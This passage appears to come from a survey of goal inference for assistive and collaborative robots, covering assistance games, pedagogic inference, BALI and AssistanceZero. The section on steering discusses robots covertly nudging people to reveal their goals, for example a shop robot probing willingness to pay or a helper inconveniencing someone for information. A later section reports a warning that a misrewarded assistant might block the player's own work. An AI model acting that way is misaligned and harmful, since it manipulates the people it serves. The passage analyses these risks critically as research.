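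*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) involved a larger group, ten adults with severe physical impairments. They described how they wanted an assistive robot to behave, including its speed, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. A hidden person controlled the robot's arm as it fetched objects in a kitchen, so the trial tested ways of learning these preferences, not whether a robot can infer what someone is reaching for.

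One case in *SAPS* (2026) is the clearest reason not to assume that disabled users want more help. The system blends a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia tried it, operating large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders, and preferred to steer the robot arm without assistance. He reported a workload 49% below the main user study's average when steering directly and 4% above it with assistance.

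He was also a very experienced robot operator, which the researchers think may explain his preference. They suggest studying whether more practice with shared autonomy would reduce the workload for such users. One case cannot separate the effects of his disability, experience and equipment, but it shows that a designer should not set the amount of help by diagnosis alone.

Trials at home would also test whether designers have judged correctly how serious mistakes are. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have tested much of shared autonomy in laboratories or similar settings, where failures do little harm. A few recent studies have placed robots in disabled people's homes for several days. In a laboratory, reaching for the wrong cup may waste 10 seconds. If the same mistake at home spills a drink that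 takes five minutes to clean up, a robot that would save only 3 seconds by choosing the right cup should take over only when it is at least 99% sure.

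## Working with a person who responds to the robot

A person who works with a robot soon notices that it reacts to what she does. She may then choose her actions partly to inform it, for example by holding up an empty mug on her way to the sink. A robot that expects her to take the most efficient path will treat the extra movement as noise, or as evidence for some other goal. The robot's actions also change hers. If it has already fetched the bread she needs, she will do something else, so her next step no longer shows what she would have done alone.

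### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both know the prior probability of each possible one. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function. Other researchers call this an assistance game.

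If the person wants coffee in the morning, a robot that shares her reward gains when she gets coffee, without wanting any for itself. The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot and gives the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ (theta) to her and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

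Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and act on the average, 0.25. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The same comparison favours making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert's usual behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects it.

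Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that solving a single POMDP gives the best pair of strategies. Its hidden state combines the state of the world with the reward function, and the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for the reward functions, not the whole history. This reduction makes the problem much easier to solve than most games with private information. However, the solution assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on their strategies in advance, which they normally cannot do.

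A simulated navigation experiment with 500 random reward functions and no real people compared an expert demonstrator with a teaching one. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good areas. The robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately consistent. It learned nothing if it modelled the behaviour as random, and if it modelled the behaviour as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

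### Two readings of the same walk

A robot can also interpret an action differently if it assumes that the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows the pavement is allowed and watches someone to find out whether it may also cross some grass.

Suppose the robot considers the grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the two routes are equally good for her. If the grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If it is allowed and she isn't thinking about the robot, she takes either route with probability 1/2. If it is allowed and she wants to teach the robot, she always takes the grass, because only that would show the robot it is allowed.

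She takes the pavement. On the literal reading, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "allowed" and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "forbidden", so the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3. On the pedagogic reading, that probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

### A robot that expects to be taught

A year before the drone study, Fisac, Gates and colleagues added this kind of reasoning to the assistance game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). They call a person pedagogic if they choose informative actions, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets those actions as chosen to inform it. People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the guests have left" usually concludes that others are still there, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

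The person in their model is noisily rational:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where θ now stands for her goal, a_H and a_R are her action and the robot's, and b is the robot's current belief about θ. The Q-value counts the reward that the pair can expect together, including what the robot will do after it has updated its belief. An action can therefore have a high Q-value just because it corrects a misunderstanding.

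The robot uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The two calculations depend on each other, because the value of a hint depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when she would give the hint. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to look for a pair of rules that are consistent with each other. They assume that she can see the robot's action before choosing hers and can work out what it currently believes.

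The test was a cooking task with simulated people. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew which recipe she wanted, and fails to work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it infers that she wants soup.

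The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal when there were four possible recipes and the robot began with no preference among them.

| Person's β | Literal robot, person who ignores its beliefs | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the person is very noisy. But the robot and the person both change between the two columns, so the table shows how well a matched pair can do, not how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

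A person and a robot may disagree about what a hint means even when both expect the person to teach. Suppose the person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the red object would work equally well if both expected it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, here matching the button to the object's colour, and that a robot would need to do the same. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that the best action for one goal may also be the best for another, so some hints can remain ambiguous.

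### When the person is not teaching

Assuming that she is teaching carries a risk. Suppose the robot now has to make a delivery across the grass. Crossing saves 30 seconds if it is allowed, but is as bad as losing a minute if it is forbidden. The robot can also ask, which takes 5 seconds.

If she took the grass, both kinds of robot cross it. If she took the pavement, the literal robot thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed, so it asks, which saves 5 seconds on average. The pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden and goes round without asking. The table gives the average seconds saved per delivery.

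| | She is not teaching | She is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 7.5 | 15 |

A wrong assumption reduces the pragmatic robot's performance more, so in this example it does better on average only if more than 60% of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the same order, apart from possible ties, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, and the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan also assume that a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching. It follows that mistaking someone who isn't teaching for a teacher is at least as bad as failing to recognize a teacher.

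They then used data on 60 real people, recruited online for an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each participant moved through grids with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One condition rewarded only the participant's own score. In the other, participants acted as teachers and also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing their path. The teachers tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

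Milli and Dragan gave these paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and each had to infer which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. Both robots modelled people as noisily rational, but the pragmatic robot also assumed that people valued increasing the probability a literal observer gave to the right answer. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with teachers.

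One likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach. Milli and Dragan found some evidence for this, but estimating how much each person taught did not help. They also show that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences, a problem that Shah and colleagues' learned biases also had. The participants believed they were teaching another person, so they might have taught a robot differently. Still, the results support the literal reading as a default, since the literal robot also benefited when people chose informative paths.

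### Steering people towards revealing choices

A robot can also take the initiative by steering people towards situations where different goals call for different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues presented such a robot in September 2026 in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, and they call these situations critical decision points.

To find them, the robot predicts what a person with each possible goal would do next and adds up how much the predictions differ for every pair of goals. Suppose 90% of people making oatmeal would fetch salt next and 10% would fetch sugar, and the reverse is true of people making a parfait. The two predictions then differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone would fetch a spoon next, the predictions are the same, and watching her doesn't help the robot tell which dish she is making.

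In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot looks four steps ahead and prefers actions that are useful for many meals and should lead to an informative response. For example, if the person might be making salad or stew, the robot finishes gathering the ingredients that both need. The person then has to put the kale in a bowl or a pan, which reveals the meal.

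The human model is a large set of correct, noise-free action sequences for each recipe, and the simulated people followed such sequences too. A neural network trained on 300,000 of these sequences estimated the probability of each meal. The meals took 18.7 steps on average, and the table shows how many extra steps the pair needed.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
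| Choosing actions that should reveal the most about the goal | 7.02 |
| Steering without considering earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering | 11.0 |

Steering worked far better than the alternatives, although the comparison with Bayesian Delegation is not entirely fair, because that method looked only two steps ahead. The rules of the task also helped, because neither player could wait or repeat an action. Once the robot had taken the common steps, the person had to do something revealing. A real cook could wait. In Fisac and colleagues' soup example, waiting was itself the informative action.

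No independent participants took part. One of the researchers cooked two meals with a real robot arm. The meals took one and three extra steps with the new method, and between seven and ten with the other methods.

In the second task, hide-and-seek, a seeker robot tried to catch a hider that followed one of several planned routes and fled whenever it saw the seeker. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In four simulated environments, this strategy caught the hider sooner than random exploration or direct pursuit. With real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, it took 27 time steps on average, 39 fewer than random exploration and 24 fewer than pursuit.

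### Is steering manipulation?

The hide-and-seek result shows that the method works just as well against a person's interests. The hider loses because the robot predicts how she will react and acts so that she unknowingly reveals her plan. A shop robot could use the same approach to find out how much a customer is willing to pay.

A robot meant to help a person can still inconvenience her to learn something of little use. In an assistance game, information has value only if it helps the person, but in Ghose and colleagues' planner, the designer sets a separate weight for information. The robot could therefore block a corridor for 10 seconds to see which way she turns, even if knowing this lets it save her only 3 seconds, which would leave her 7 seconds worse off than without its help.

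Steering may also change the goal it is supposed to reveal. Someone who hasn't decided between oatmeal and a parfait may choose the parfait because the robot has already fetched the yogurt. The method assumes her goal is fixed from the start, so the robot would treat the choice it caused as evidence of what she wanted all along.

Fetching a spoon she will need anyway is hard to object to. Steering her becomes more troubling when it leaves her worse off, when she doesn't know about it, or when she would rather keep her goal private. A designer could limit the robot to actions that are useful whatever her goal is, and have it ask a question when these are not enough. She can see that a question is an attempt to learn her goal, and she can refuse to answer.

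### Combining actions with language

A robot that asks questions has to decide when an answer is worth the interruption. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) introduces BALI, a method for making this decision without a fixed list of goals. For example, a person might say she wants a healthy breakfast and then fetch some oats. A large language model generates meals that fit both her words and her actions, scores them, and updates the list as she continues. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely meals.

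The robot asks a question when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that reflects how disruptive it would be to interrupt the person at that moment. The uncertainty is the entropy of the robot's probabilities, scaled so that 1 means all the listed meals are equally likely. If two meals are listed, probabilities of 70% and 30% give an uncertainty of 0.88, and probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would ask only in the first case. The threshold rises after each question and then falls again, which prevents a series of interruptions.

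The robot picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, such as "Warm or chilled?" to distinguish oatmeal from a parfait. But it decides when to ask without considering how much a wrong guess would matter. It can ask as early about two meals that differ only in a final topping as about two that need different pans.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials with people who made no mistakes. The table shows how many mistakes the robot made on average when it did not know the list of 30 possible meals.

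| Method | Mistakes per meal |
|---|---|
| Language model that sees only the stated preferences and available actions | 11.4 to 13.1 |
| Actions only | 11.8 |
| Goal inference from dialogue only | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 3.1 to 4.1 |

When the robot could ask questions, it asked about two per meal. When it couldn't, BALI's first guess at the meal was right 57.5% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% for the method that used only dialogue. Yet BALI made far fewer mistakes, probably in large part because it planned ahead, which the dialogue method didn't do. When the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways to prepare each, and could also ask questions, it made no mistakes.

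BALI's human model is a language model's assessment of which actions suit a goal, so there is no β to estimate and no formula to check. Real people took part in only three demonstrations, and they were members of the research group who had not worked on the project. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, which would be slow for a shared kitchen.

### A building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

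*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the assistance game at a much larger scale and tested the result with real people. An AI assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, but can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

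A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action. Their neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves. If the assistant considered only the immediate reward, it would place any block that was more than 50% likely to be correct, the same threshold at which a doctor with c = 0.5 would treat.

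The researchers needed a simulated player to train the assistant, so they compared eight human models, partly using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. The table shows four of them. A lower prediction error means the model assigned a higher probability to what people actually did.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
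| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner that maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model was the least accurate at predicting people's actions and built much too fast. Pure imitation was the most accurate, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, piKL, which was nearly as accurate as pure imitation and built at about the same speed as people. Its predictions also depend on earlier actions, so like the Boltzmann Policy Distribution, it can represent differences between players that last throughout a game.

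The model doesn't explicitly represent what the assistant believes, so it isn't pedagogic in Fisac and colleagues' sense. But half the recorded sessions included a human helper, so the model could learn some of the ways people guide a partner.

With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When a participant removed a wrong block or two, the new assistant often removed the others.

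This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful helper for real people. The comparison with imitation is weaker, because the imitating assistant learned from recordings of a human helper in only nine sessions. Building a Minecraft house is also an unusually clear goal, with a definite right answer for every block.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the standard method's assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, which made the training signal clearer. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the player from building in order to place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work that the player would have done just as well.

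### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistance game still assumes that the person has one true reward function, and in the standard game that function stays fixed. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that people's goals change and that behaviour may not identify them. Changing goals are the more serious problem, because the robot may keep working towards a goal that the person has given up. It can often act sensibly while several reward functions remain possible.

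One proposal is for a robot to maximise people's ability to attain many possible goals, rather than try to infer their actual goal. For example, a robot in an office with two corridors might keep both clear without asking where anyone was going. A person who can reliably attain any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power under the proposed measure, and one who can attain any of eight has 3 bits. The measure also gives more weight to increasing the power of people who have little.

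Such a robot would have less reason to steer a person just to discover her goal, but it might also be less useful to someone who wants her coffee. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that the approach can make robots both safe and useful, but their paper is theoretical. The robot would still need a model of how people act when they pursue each possible goal, because people's power depends on what they would manage to do.
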